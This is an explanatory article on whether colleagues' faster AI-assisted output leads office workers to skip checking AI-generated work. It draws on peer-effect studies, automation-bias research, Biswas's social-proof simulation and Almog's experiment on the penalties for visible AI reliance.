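# Peer productivity pressure and unchecked delegation to AI at work

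## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Office workers now hand much of their drafting, coding and research to generative AI, software that produces text or code on request. According to a figure cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), 42% of US technology employees use AI daily at work. People pass on some of the output without reading it. Unreviewed delegation means giving a task to AI and using or passing on the result without checking it. Checking, which research papers often call verification, is any effort to find errors before someone uses the output. One suspected cause of unreviewed delegation is peer productivity pressure, the push to work faster that comes from colleagues' visible output rather than a manager's order.

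A hypothetical analyst writes company reports for an investment firm. Each report takes her four days, three to write it and one to check the figures against the sources. Two teammates start drafting with AI and finish their reports in two days. Nobody tells her to hurry, but she starts drafting with AI too. Her writing now takes two days, and the source check makes her a day slower than her teammates. She reduces the check to a glance at the figures that look odd, and within a month she has stopped doing it.

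She can see when her teammates deliver, but not whether they open their sources. A software worker in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that reviewing plausible but faulty AI code took longer than writing the feature from scratch. If checking takes that long, her teammates may be ahead partly because they skip checks, and she is trying to match a pace that nobody could keep while checking. Her teammates may also be passing work on to others. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that the effort a sender saves can fall to the recipient, who does not always know that AI was used.

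### Four links

The story of the analyst joins four separate claims:

1. Colleagues' use of AI leads others to use AI.
2. Colleagues' higher output raises the pace that counts as normal.
3. The new pace, or a norm of not checking, leads people to check less.
4. Reduced checking becomes a lasting transfer of judgement from the worker to the AI.

Each link in the claim needs its own evidence. A whole department can pick up a tool from one enthusiast and still check its work as carefully as before. People can also keep up a faster pace without checking less, by writing shorter reports, working longer evenings or using the hours that AI saves on drafting.

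The best-known evidence on pace comes from supermarket checkouts. Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, used scanner data from a large grocery chain to measure how fast each cashier worked as colleagues came on and off shift. When the average productivity of the colleagues on a shift was 10% higher, a cashier's effort was about 1.7% higher. This is a peer effect, a change in one person's behaviour caused by the behaviour of colleagues. Cashiers sped up when fast colleagues could see them, but not when they could see fast colleagues without being seen, so Mas and Moretti attributed the effect to social pressure. The study supports the idea that colleagues can set a pace, but it cannot show what happens to checking, because cashiers have no AI drafts to check. Cashiers also made up only a small fraction of the difference in colleagues' speed, whereas the imaginary analyst closes the whole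 gap.

The claim that workers who skip checks have lastingly handed their judgement to AI needs separate evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish a single failure of judgement from overdependence, a pattern in which someone keeps substituting the system's output for their own thinking, and note that each can occur without the other. For example, an analyst who stops checking her sources during a busy quarter but resumes in the summer has not lastingly handed over her judgement.

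Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, found both outcomes among 43 software engineering students on a semester-long team project. They use an existing distinction between cognitive offloading, the strategic delegation of a discrete task to a tool, and cognitive surrender, the adoption of a tool's output with minimal scrutiny. Some students let AI make design decisions and then write code they could no longer evaluate, until they were stuck with a codebase they did not understand and relied on AI even more. Others reclaimed their judgement, and their accounts suggest that relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI helped. These students' descriptions of one course show that surrender can deepen or reverse, but not how often either happens in paid work. Questionnaires may also miss surrender, since it did not show up in the study's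 fixed-choice survey questions and appeared only when students wrote or spoke in their own words.

If the last link held across many workplaces, it would matter for human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to notice, question and correct what AI systems do.

### Using AI, relying on it, and leaving it unchecked

Using AI means having it produce something, and relying on it means acting on what it produced. Delegating without review means acting on the output without first looking for errors. If the analyst asks for a draft and throws it away, she has used AI but not relied on it. If she opens every source, finds the figures sound and sends the draft, she has relied on AI after checking its work. She has delegated without review only if she sends the draft without checking it.

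Counting AI users cannot distinguish these cases, and measuring reliance still cannot distinguish the checked report from the unchecked one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people handle false answers from AI advisors, reports that nearly every study measures reliance, but that scepticism and verification often go unmeasured.

Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as an action, and they observe that the wish to save time or reduce workload can also lead people to rely on AI. So the analyst may distrust the draft and send it anyway. A label saying that AI makes mistakes would then give her no new information. In an experiment mentioned in the review of AI advisors, a generic warning of that sort did not change how far people followed diagnostic advice.

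Unchecked use is sometimes the sensible choice, because checking costs time and does not always find anything. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, builds a model that makes the trade-off exact. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. Suppose the AI is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%. Accepting everything unread then earns 0.85 on average, so even flawless checking and repair could add no more than 0.15. In the model the gain from checking is

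½ × P(partly correct) × *m* + P(wrong) × *e* × *p*,

where *m* is the chance of upgrading a partly correct answer, *e* the chance of spotting a wrong one, and *p* the chance of then getting the task right unaided. For someone with *m* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the gain is 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.065. If the time and effort of checking are worth more than that, this person does better to accept the answer unread.

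Whether checking is worth the time depends on the stakes. An error may do far more harm in a report that clients trade on than in an internal note. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly describes lawyers' duty as verification in proportion to the task and the tool. The answer also depends on whose time and losses are counted. The analyst spends her own time checking, while much of the harm from a wrong figure falls on the firm and its clients, so skipping the check can benefit her but hurt them.

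Overreliance, by contrast, means accepting AI output that is wrong, so it is a mistake by definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, and uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Agreeing with the AI does not show this ability, because a user who accepts everything from an accurate system will mostly be right. A fair test must measure both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

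Overreliance is judged by the result, so it can occur even when a person's policy on checking is sound. With the 80/10/10 figures, someone who rightly decides that checking isn't worth the effort will still pass on some wrong answers. So a rise in uncaught errors is, alone, weak evidence that people check too little.

### Automation bias, complacency and social proof

Psychologists studied how people miss machine errors in aviation and healthcare long before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, repeats the formal definition, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, an AI draft leaves out a pending lawsuit, and the analyst never looks for one. In a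 commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst prints the draft's claim that revenue rose when it had fallen.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that definitions of complacency generally describe a person who monitors an automated system less often than some proper rate, and whose lapses lead to failures. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments because the autopilot has always held its course fits this definition if the lapse leads to a failure. The proper rate is hard to define because someone who checks less often because the tool has improved may not be complacent. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, which suggests a role for habituation, a decline in attention after repeated exposure to output that is mostly fine. For example, an analyst who has found no errors in forty reports may only skim the next one.

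Neither idea requires colleagues to be involved. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Teammates who raise the pace could create that competition for attention, but a busy week could also create it.

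Social proof does require other people, because it means taking what others are seen to do as a sign that it is normal or safe. Biswas gives the example of a professional who watches colleagues accept AI answers unchecked. This differs from the mechanism at the checkouts, where cashiers responded to being watched, because it depends on workers observing their colleagues. In most offices they have little to observe, since nobody can see whether a colleague has opened a source.

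Software teams are an exception. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. For example, a programmer might propose a new way for an online shop to calculate tax. A colleague reads the altered lines, queries one, and approves the change once the programmer has fixed it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for each request keeps the comments, the reviews and a timeline of activity. Researchers can use these records to study checking without asking people about it, although an approval does not prove that the reviewer read the code closely.

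### Where the pressure comes from

Peer pressure is one of at least three reasons to hurry, and the others can look much the same from the outside.

Managers are an obvious source of pressure. A participant in the technostress study said "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work in less time. Fortune (2026) also describes expectations rising as AI saves hours. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 14 developers, reports one participant's opinion that AI code is accepted without meaningful review partly because executives push the tools without understanding their weaknesses. In the study's own coding sessions, 12 of the 14 left security out of their first prompts, and one of them said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job.

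The fear of losing one's job acts over a longer period. Gallup finds that workers in occupations more exposed to AI are more likely to fear being replaced by it, and the gap between them and less exposed workers began to widen in early 2026. This fear could push someone to produce more even if every colleague worked slowly. It could also lead them to check work carefully instead, if they think catching errors makes them hard to replace.

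In practice, pressure from colleagues and pressure from management mix. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a large Danish software company that appointed some of its own practitioners as "AI ambassadors" and gave staff a "maturity model" for assessing their AI use. A nudge from an ambassador comes from a colleague but also carries out a management plan. Cassee and colleagues name three conditions that pushed their students towards surrender, none of which is a faster teammate: unfamiliar technologies, delivery pressure outside their control, and an expectation that they use AI.

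The three sources of pressure should produce different patterns. A manager's new deadline reaches the whole team at once, regardless of who sits near whom. Peer productivity pressure should vary with whose output a worker can see and who can see theirs. Fear of losing one's job should vary by occupation and persist even in people who work alone.

### Three accounts

Three accounts compete to explain what colleagues do to checking.

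- **Colleagues wear down checking:** fast output and visible unchecked use make skipping the check feel normal, and in Biswas's simulation this feeds on itself.
- **Colleagues restrain reliance on AI:** people do not want to look dependent on a machine, and in the experiments of *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could observe it.
- **Workers would check less anyway:** checking is costly, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a rational worker with no biases, in a model with no colleagues, can still delegate too much and check too little.

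They disagree about what one should observe when tasks, tools and deadlines stay the same:

| Observation | Colleagues wear down checking | Colleagues restrain reliance | Workers would check less anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers start to see colleagues accept AI output unread | Checking falls | Little change while their own AI use stays in view | No change |
| Others start to see how much a worker relies on AI | Reliance holds or rises, if speed wins approval | Reliance falls | No change |
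| Some people use AI alone for months, others in teams | Checking falls further in teams | Checking falls further among those alone | Checking falls equally in both |

Most workplace records could show a decline in checking over time, but that decline would fit the accounts in the first and last columns equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare people who can see their colleagues with people who cannot. Different accounts may also be true of different workers, or of the same worker at different times. The analyst, for example, might hide her use of AI from her manager while copying the habits of the teammate at the next desk.

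## The case that colleagues wear down checking

The analyst's teammates could lead her to check less in three ways. By delivering reports faster, they could shorten the time everyone expects a report to take. She could learn that they send AI drafts without reading them and conclude that the check is optional. And if she also reviews their reports, she will have more to review as AI helps them write faster.

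These routes can reinforce one another. Suppose a reviewer with too much to read approves a forty-page report in five minutes. Colleagues who notice the quick approval assume that nobody reads closely any more. They stop checking their own drafts and deliver sooner, which adds to the reviewer's backlog. This can happen without anyone deciding that checking is unimportant or any manager asking for more speed.

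### Colleagues' output and the expected pace

People speed up to match colleagues they will never meet. In *The Causes of Peer Effects in Production*, Horton and Zeckhauser (2016) hired anonymous workers to label images on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. In one experiment, workers labelled an image, assessed the work of a peer who had written many labels or few, and then labelled a second image. Those who had seen a productive peer wrote more labels the second time. In another experiment, the researchers stated exactly how much output they wanted, and nearly everyone complied. Workers who then assessed someone who had exceeded the request later exceeded it too.

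Horton and Zeckhauser attribute this to a sense of fairness about relative effort. A slow cashier leaves colleagues with longer queues, which could explain the pressure that Mas and Moretti found at supermarket checkouts. Labellers had no such reason to mind a slow peer, but they still punished low-output peers when Horton and Zeckhauser let them split a bonus or recommend refusing payment. Those who had produced the most punished hardest. So even if the analyst's firm assured her that four days is fine, she might still feel that she owes the team a report in two.

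Over months, such extra effort can become the norm. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person US technology company with broad access to generative AI. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. In an interview with Counts, Ye describes a cycle in which people who can do more produce more, which raises expectations and pushes them to do still more. She also warns that constant switching between tasks can impair judgement and increase errors. But much of the push came from the workers' own excitement about the tools, and it is unclear from the interview how much came from colleagues.

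Some workplaces make the comparison with colleagues explicit. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard ranking the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) they used. A high rank reflects heavy use, whether or not the user reads any of the output. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, predicts that developers with incentives to maximise output could become more willing to accept poor AI code without rigorous review. The prediction is plausible, but DORA provides no measurements of how carefully people on leaderboards check AI output.

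Workers who need to save time have a reason to check less. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* notes that co-workers often cannot fully see how someone verifies and corrects AI results, so they judge from whatever cues they can observe. The analyst's teammates will notice if she drops a section from her report, but if she skips the source check, they will notice only that she finished sooner, at least until an error comes to light.

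Some evidence suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, 28 participants made judgements with AI advice, with and without time pressure. Their average reliance, measured by how far they moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The effect is modest, and the experimenters, rather than colleagues, imposed the time pressure. Moving closer to the AI's answer is also not quite the same as skipping a check.

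Police call handlers are a counterexample. *Peer pressure and manager pressure in organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, 2023) reports that Greater Manchester Police's emergency call handlers took 7% more calls when colleagues occupied both neighbouring desks, and it found no harm to the quality of their work. The handlers slowed down again when a neighbour left, so they probably had spare capacity. The analyst, with her two-day deadline, has none. Peer pressure can therefore raise output safely up to a point, but it endangers checking once people have no spare capacity left.

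In the same study, the effect of a neighbour was 60% larger when the same manager evaluated both handlers. Battiston and colleagues suggest that handlers worked harder in front of a colleague partly because the colleague might tell the manager what they thought of them. The analyst may likewise worry less about her teammates' opinion than about what they might mention to her boss.

### Skipping the check as a norm

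If the analyst learns that her teammates never open their sources, she may stop opening hers even when she has time. Studies of older kinds of checking show people following their colleagues' standards. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) used data on more than three million vehicle emissions tests to follow inspectors who worked at more than one organisation. The same inspector passed cars at different rates in different workplaces, adjusting to local norms. The parallel with checking is close because an inspector's job is to find faults. However, the norm may come from a firm's owners as much as from fellow inspectors, and a high pass rate could mean that inspectors found faults and passed the cars anyway.

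*Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene* found that health-care workers were significantly less likely to wash their hands when a peer or higher-ranking person in the room with them did not. Like checking, handwashing takes time, usually makes no visible difference, and occasionally prevents serious harm. But the hospital workers could see whether a colleague washed, while office workers have to rely on colleagues' remarks or guess from how quickly the work arrives, and they can guess wrong. A teammate who delivers in two days may have checked every figure that evening, in which case the analyst would be copying a norm that does not exist.

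A shared norm may also soften the consequences of a mistake. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and preparing a market analysis that the client then disliked. In the story, they had seen whether others in the firm usually chose an AI tool or a senior analyst's advice, and had then used one of the two themselves. Participants felt more regret when they had used AI, but the difference was smaller when AI was the usual choice. Whether they had observed colleagues or a superior made no significant difference.

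The experiment was about whether to use AI at all, and it measured imagined regret. If the result carries over to checking, people would worry less about skipping a check when everyone else skips it, even if the AI were no better, because a bad outcome would feel less like their own fault.

### More work for reviewers

A reviewer can check less even if she doesn't want to match her colleagues' pace or copy their habits. Suppose she has six hours a week for review and receives twelve pull requests, which gives her half an hour for each. If her colleagues use AI to produce twice as many, she has fifteen minutes for each, and even less time per line if the changes are longer. She can ask for more time, let the queue grow, or read less closely.

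Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. When asked to compare their experience with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42% of respondents said they more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said less often.

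These are reviewers' own impressions of how they have changed, and the pressure they describe does not all come from colleagues. In interviews, developers blamed the volume of work and impatient authors, but also leaders who assumed AI had made everything quick. Still, this route needs the fewest psychological assumptions of the three. It also weakens the second reader's check, which would catch errors from the other two routes and matters most when the author has not read the draft.

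### Biswas's simulation of social proof

Biswas formally models how visible unchecked use of AI could wear down checking. The simulation has 400 agents, who each face one task at every one of 100 steps. An agent can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking, or use the AI and verify its answer. Agents differ in ability and verification skill, and each task has a difficulty *d* between 0 and 1.

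The agent first estimates what each option is worth by taking its expected score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a correct one, and subtracting the effort involved:

- Solving alone is worth the agent's chance of success, minus the effort of solving.
- Accepting is worth the score the agent expects from the AI, minus a small cost of using it.
- Verifying is worth the same as accepting, plus the expected gain from catching and repairing errors, minus a cost of checking that Biswas sets at 0.20 × *d*.

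The agent then chooses with some randomness, with the probability of each option proportional to exp(*θ* × its value). A higher *θ* makes agents pick the better option more reliably. At Biswas's usual setting, *θ* = 10, an option worth 0.1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one worth 0.3 more is about 20 times as likely.

After each task, the agent updates its beliefs about the AI, which are like a running tally of correct, partly correct and wrong answers. An agent that checks the answer adds a full count to the right category. An agent that accepts the answer unread adds a smaller count, and may record a bad answer as a better one because it hasn't looked for the error. People who stop checking therefore learn less about the AI, and what they learn is too favourable.

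Biswas models social proof by adding *s* × *π* to the value of accepting. Here *π* is the share of the agent's neighbours who accepted AI output unverified at the previous step, with influential neighbours counting for more, and *s* is how strongly agents respond to that share.

Suppose an agent expects checking to add 0.065 to its score, as in the earlier example of an AI that is correct 80% of the time. On a task of difficulty 0.5, checking also subtracts 0.10, so accepting is worth 0.035 more than verifying and is about 1.4 times as likely. If the agent's opinion of the AI stays the same but *s* is 0.3 and half the neighbours skip the check, accepting gains another 0.15 and becomes about 6 times as likely as verifying. If all the neighbours skip it, accepting becomes about 28 times as likely.

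Biswas's main results come from a setting with a weak AI and hard tasks. As *s* rises from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices in which agents verify falls from 0.29 to 0.002, and overreliance rises from 0.30 to 0.52. Biswas calculates overreliance as the average score lost by accepting AI answers unverified, with a wrong answer counting as 1 and a partly correct one as ½. Agents come to expect only about half marks from the AI, so a loss of 0.52 is roughly what would result if they accepted every answer without checking.

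Nobody has measured *s*, the strength of social proof, in an office. Biswas chose a range of values to simulate, and the top of that range is high. When *s* = 0.6 and every neighbour skips the check, going along with them is worth 0.6, more than half the value of getting the answer right. The simulation shows that social proof this strong would be enough to end checking, but not whether real colleagues exert anything close to it.

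### Why contact alone leaves the average unchanged

Agents in the model also learn about the AI from one another, but this learning alone does not spread overreliance.

Take three colleagues whose trust in an AI tool is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each talks to the other two and moves halfway towards their average. The sceptic rises to 0.425, the enthusiast falls to 0.575, and the one in the middle stays at 0.5. They now agree more closely, but their average trust is still 0.5. Biswas proves that this holds whenever everyone's opinion carries the same total weight in the group. The rule is

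*τ*′ = (1 − *λ*)*τ* + *λWτ*,

where *τ* lists everyone's trust, *λ* is how far people move, and *W* is a table of who listens to whom. If every row and every column of *W* adds up to 1, the average of *τ*′ equals the average of *τ*.

Unequal influence doesn't have to change the average either. If colleagues pass on their own experiences with the tool, and the most influential people haven't been unusually lucky or unlucky with it, the group hears a fair sample of how well the tool works. In the simulations without social proof, overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31, whether the network was random or had a few highly connected hubs. With social proof, it rose to about 0.51 in both kinds of network.

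The result does not hold when agents share opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected agents, the hubs, hold unusual views. When the hubs started out distrustful, average trust settled at 0.455, compared with 0.530 when they had no particular leaning, and overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. So a well-connected sceptic can make a team more careful. Hubs that started out trusting raised average trust to 0.549 but barely changed behaviour, because agents in that setting already relied on the AI heavily.

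If the analyst's teammates tell her about the errors they found, she learns what she would have learned from checking more reports herself, so a talkative team is not in itself a risk. The risk arises when she skips the check because her teammates do.

### A tipping point on paper

Biswas also studies a simplified version with only two options, skipping the check and being careful. It belongs to the same family as the threshold models that researchers use to explain how new products spread. In this version the share of people who skip the check, *u*, settles where

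*u* = *σ*(*θ*(*su* − *c*)),

with *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here *c* is the advantage of being careful when nobody else skips the check. The more people skip it, the larger *su* becomes, and the more attractive skipping is for the next person.

With *θ* = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.30, the equation becomes *u* = *σ*(6*u* − 3), which has three solutions, at about 7%, 50% and 93%. Suppose the right-hand side gives next week's share based on this week's. If 40% skip the check this week, 35% will skip it next week and 29% the week after, with the share continuing to fall towards 7%. If 60% skip it, the share rises to 65%, then 71%, and continues towards 93%. A team at exactly 50% would stay there, but any small change would move it towards one of the other two solutions. Two teams with the same tools and the same people could therefore end up at opposite extremes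 because one skipped more checks in its first month.

This happens only under narrow conditions. The product *θs* must exceed 4, and with these values of *θ* and *s*, the advantage of care, *c*, must lie between about 0.26 and 0.34. At *c* = 0.20 the only solution is near 98%, and at *c* = 0.40 it is near 2%. Inside the range, the outcome depends on the team's history. A careful team stays careful until *c* drops below 0.26, but once it has stopped being careful, *c* must rise above 0.34 before it becomes careful again.

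In the full simulation, verification declines smoothly as *s* rises, with no such jump. Populations that start with high trust in the AI reach the same outcome as those that start with low trust, even when *θ* is 30. Biswas attributes the difference to variety among the agents, chance, and shifts in the advantage of care as trust and tasks change. If real teams resemble the full simulation, checking would decline gradually as social proof strengthened. Biswas notes that this would be less dramatic than a sudden collapse but harder to notice.

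### What restores checking in the model

Biswas tests three remedies, again with a weak AI and hard tasks. In the baseline, agents can see one another's unverified AI use and *s* is 0.3. Under these conditions, overreliance is 0.49 and the verification rate is 0.04.

The strongest remedy makes verification visible, so that agents feel drawn to check when their neighbours check. It cuts overreliance to 0.00 and raises verification to 1.00. Weakening social proof by 40% helps less, leaving overreliance at 0.39 and verification at 0.17. Making checks easier helps least. It raises verification only to 0.12 and does not reduce regret, Biswas's main measure of harm, which is the value agents lose compared with their best available choice. Regret was 0.22 at the start and 0.24 with easier checks.

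Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier. But that ranking depends partly on how strongly the simulation applies each remedy. Visible verification can add as much as 1.0 to the value of checking, which equals the value of a correct answer and is more than three times the strongest pressure against checking. Making checking easier reduces its burden by about 0.11 on a typical hard task. Biswas reports that weaker versions of visible verification restore checking only partially, and that full verification appears above a threshold.

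The handwashing study gives mixed support for this ranking. Compliance fell substantially after the hospital moved to a new building with more sinks, which should have made washing easier. That fits the weak effect of making checks easier. But staff who entered a room with someone who washed their hands were no more likely to wash than staff who entered alone. Only bad examples changed behaviour in the hospital, whereas in the model good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects. If checking AI output works like handwashing, a firm that publicises its careful employees may see little benefit, and would do better to keep careless work from becoming the visible norm.

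### What the model leaves out

The AI in the simulation never gets better or worse, whereas real tools change every few months. If a tool got worse after an update, agents who had stopped verifying would be slow to find out, since they learn little from unverified use. Agents also respond to their neighbours' actual behaviour, not to guesses about it.

The larger omission for studying peer productivity pressure is that the agents do not compete. An agent's score does not depend on anyone else's, there are no deadlines, and no agent has to review another's work. The simulation therefore covers social proof but not the expected pace of work or the reviewer's queue. Raising the cost of checking could represent both, because an hour spent on sources sets a worker back more when colleagues are pulling ahead or work is piling up. Biswas's sensitivity analysis suggests that this would matter, since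 with a weak AI and hard tasks, the cost of checking affected overreliance more than any other setting tested.

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models competition over output. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which depends on their own expertise, and routine work, which AI makes more productive. The judge sees only the overall performance. In the model, competition leads less able contestants, but not more able ones, to put too much effort into routine work compared with someone who faces no rivals. When AI becomes powerful enough, routine work completely crowds out creative effort, and the judge can no longer tell from performance who is skilled.

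The contest does not include checking as a separate activity. Like creative effort, checking draws on expertise and is hard for the judge to see, so competition might reduce it in the same way. Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from nearly 1,500 scripts that people submitted to machine learning competitions before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot show what contestants do once AI has made routine work easy.

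Their results on rewards also suggest that competition doesn't have to make people less careful. In the model, contestants put in more creative effort when the prizes are concentrated on the top performers. Qiu and colleagues mention that Google is trying out job interviews that assess how well candidates verify AI-generated solutions. Competition with her teammates could lead the analyst to check more if her promotion depended on the accuracy of her reports, but it would give her a reason to stop checking if her promotion depended on how many she finished.

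## The case that colleagues restrain reliance on AI

The teammates who set the analyst's pace can also judge how she keeps up with it. If they see that AI wrote most of her report, they may decide that she is lazy or doubts her own reading of the accounts. If she expects that reaction, she has a reason to write more of the report herself and overrule the AI more often. By this argument, working in view of colleagues makes people less likely to delegate to AI without reviewing its output, and those whom nobody watches are the most likely to do so.

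Many studies find that people think less of AI users. Fewer find that workers rely on AI less as a result, and the most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work.

### What happened when reliance became visible

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog of Northwestern University hired 450 US freelancers in July 2025 for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. After categorising each picture, the worker saw an AI model's answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the first or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

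A human resources specialist then scored every worker, and the scores affected who could return for a second session at double pay. The chance of being offered that session ranged from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of workers to 40% for the highest.

Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often workers had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same job again with the same AI.

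Even so, the workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer less often, on 26.2% of images compared with 30.5% among workers whose reliance was private. On many images, the AI's answer already matched the worker's. Where the answers differed, workers switched 56% of the time when their reliance was visible and 64% when it was private. The visible group was also less accurate, with 76.4% of final answers correct compared with 79.1% in the private group.

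A simple model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* explains why a sensible person might accept this loss. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in her first answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. Now suppose she expects the evaluator to treat each switch as if it had cost *λ* correct answers. She should then switch only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*.

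With *κ* = 0.85 and *λ* = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.65, so a worker who is 70% sure of her answer keeps it even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

### Why the workers held back

Almog tried, without success, to remove the fear by showing an extra message to half of the workers whose reliance was visible. It told them that the specialist already knew the candidates had been carefully screened and had a solid record on Upwork. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points among workers who read the message and by 4.0 points among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet them by using less AI.

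Almog intended the message to imitate a longer relationship, in which an evaluator already knows how good a worker is. But an evaluator learns much less from an employer's sentence than from years of working with someone. The analyst's teammates may have seen her catch enough errors that they wouldn't think less of her for using AI for a draft.

Almog tested what the workers feared by letting them choose a compliment for the public feedback on their Upwork profiles. It could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Among workers whose reliance on AI stayed private, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgement. The instructions may have encouraged that fear, because they also reminded the second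 group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers. The reminder came after the images, though, so it cannot explain why that group had switched less.

The workers were also right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. Almog asked 93 of those who returned to score 20 fellow workers based only on each one's accuracy and reliance on AI. They had a financial reason to favor accurate people, because each was more likely to get a partner they had ranked highly and could earn money from that partner's later correct answers. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while an extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Three more switches to the AI therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

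In the model, that penalty corresponds to *λ* = 0.36. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who expects the penalty would keep her own answer whenever she was more than 49% sure of it. The evaluators were not lenient, even though they had all done the same job with the same AI and had themselves faced a specialist who could see how much they relied on it.

### How other people judge AI users

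Similar penalties appear in other kinds of work. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, report four experiments with 4,439 people, whose plans they had registered in advance. They found that people who use AI at work expect negative evaluations and receive them. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), gives more detail on three experiments:

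- In the first, employees expected to seem lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.
- In the second, evaluators did judge AI users that way, compared with people who had other help or none.
- In the third, participants had a material stake in choosing whom to hire, and those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

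*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Fuqua School of Business, reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who asked a colleague or used other software, so the penalty is not just for needing help.

The penalty for using AI does not depend on the work being worse. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and varied only what they were told about how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

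Managers may react much more strongly when they have not assessed the work. In 2026, Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* on managers' trust. The Hebrew article *Use of AI at Work Harms Managers' Trust in Employees* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust someone, with real money at stake. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth study, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

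One of the experiments asked supervisors whether they trusted an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not base the decision on the quality of the report. Employees who worked without AI won their trust 68% of the time, and those who used it 24%, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*

Some of that distrust may be reasonable, because a supervisor who knows only that AI was involved cannot tell a checked report from an unchecked one. If that uncertainty causes the penalty, the analyst could win back trust by showing which figures she had traced to their sources. Showing her checks would do little if supervisors simply dislike AI. The smaller penalty for identical code is consistent with uncertainty being the cause, but a rating of competence and a decision to trust are too different to compare closely.

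How harshly people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised using AI for code or schedules far less than using it for social tasks, where it suggested that the user did not care. Employees judge their bosses similarly. In research summarised in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 95% considered a supervisor's messages professional when AI had contributed little, but only 69–73% did when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. The analyst may therefore lose less respect for an AI-drafted table of revenues than for an AI-written note congratulating a colleague, although an unchecked error would do more harm in the table.

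### Less reliance without better checking

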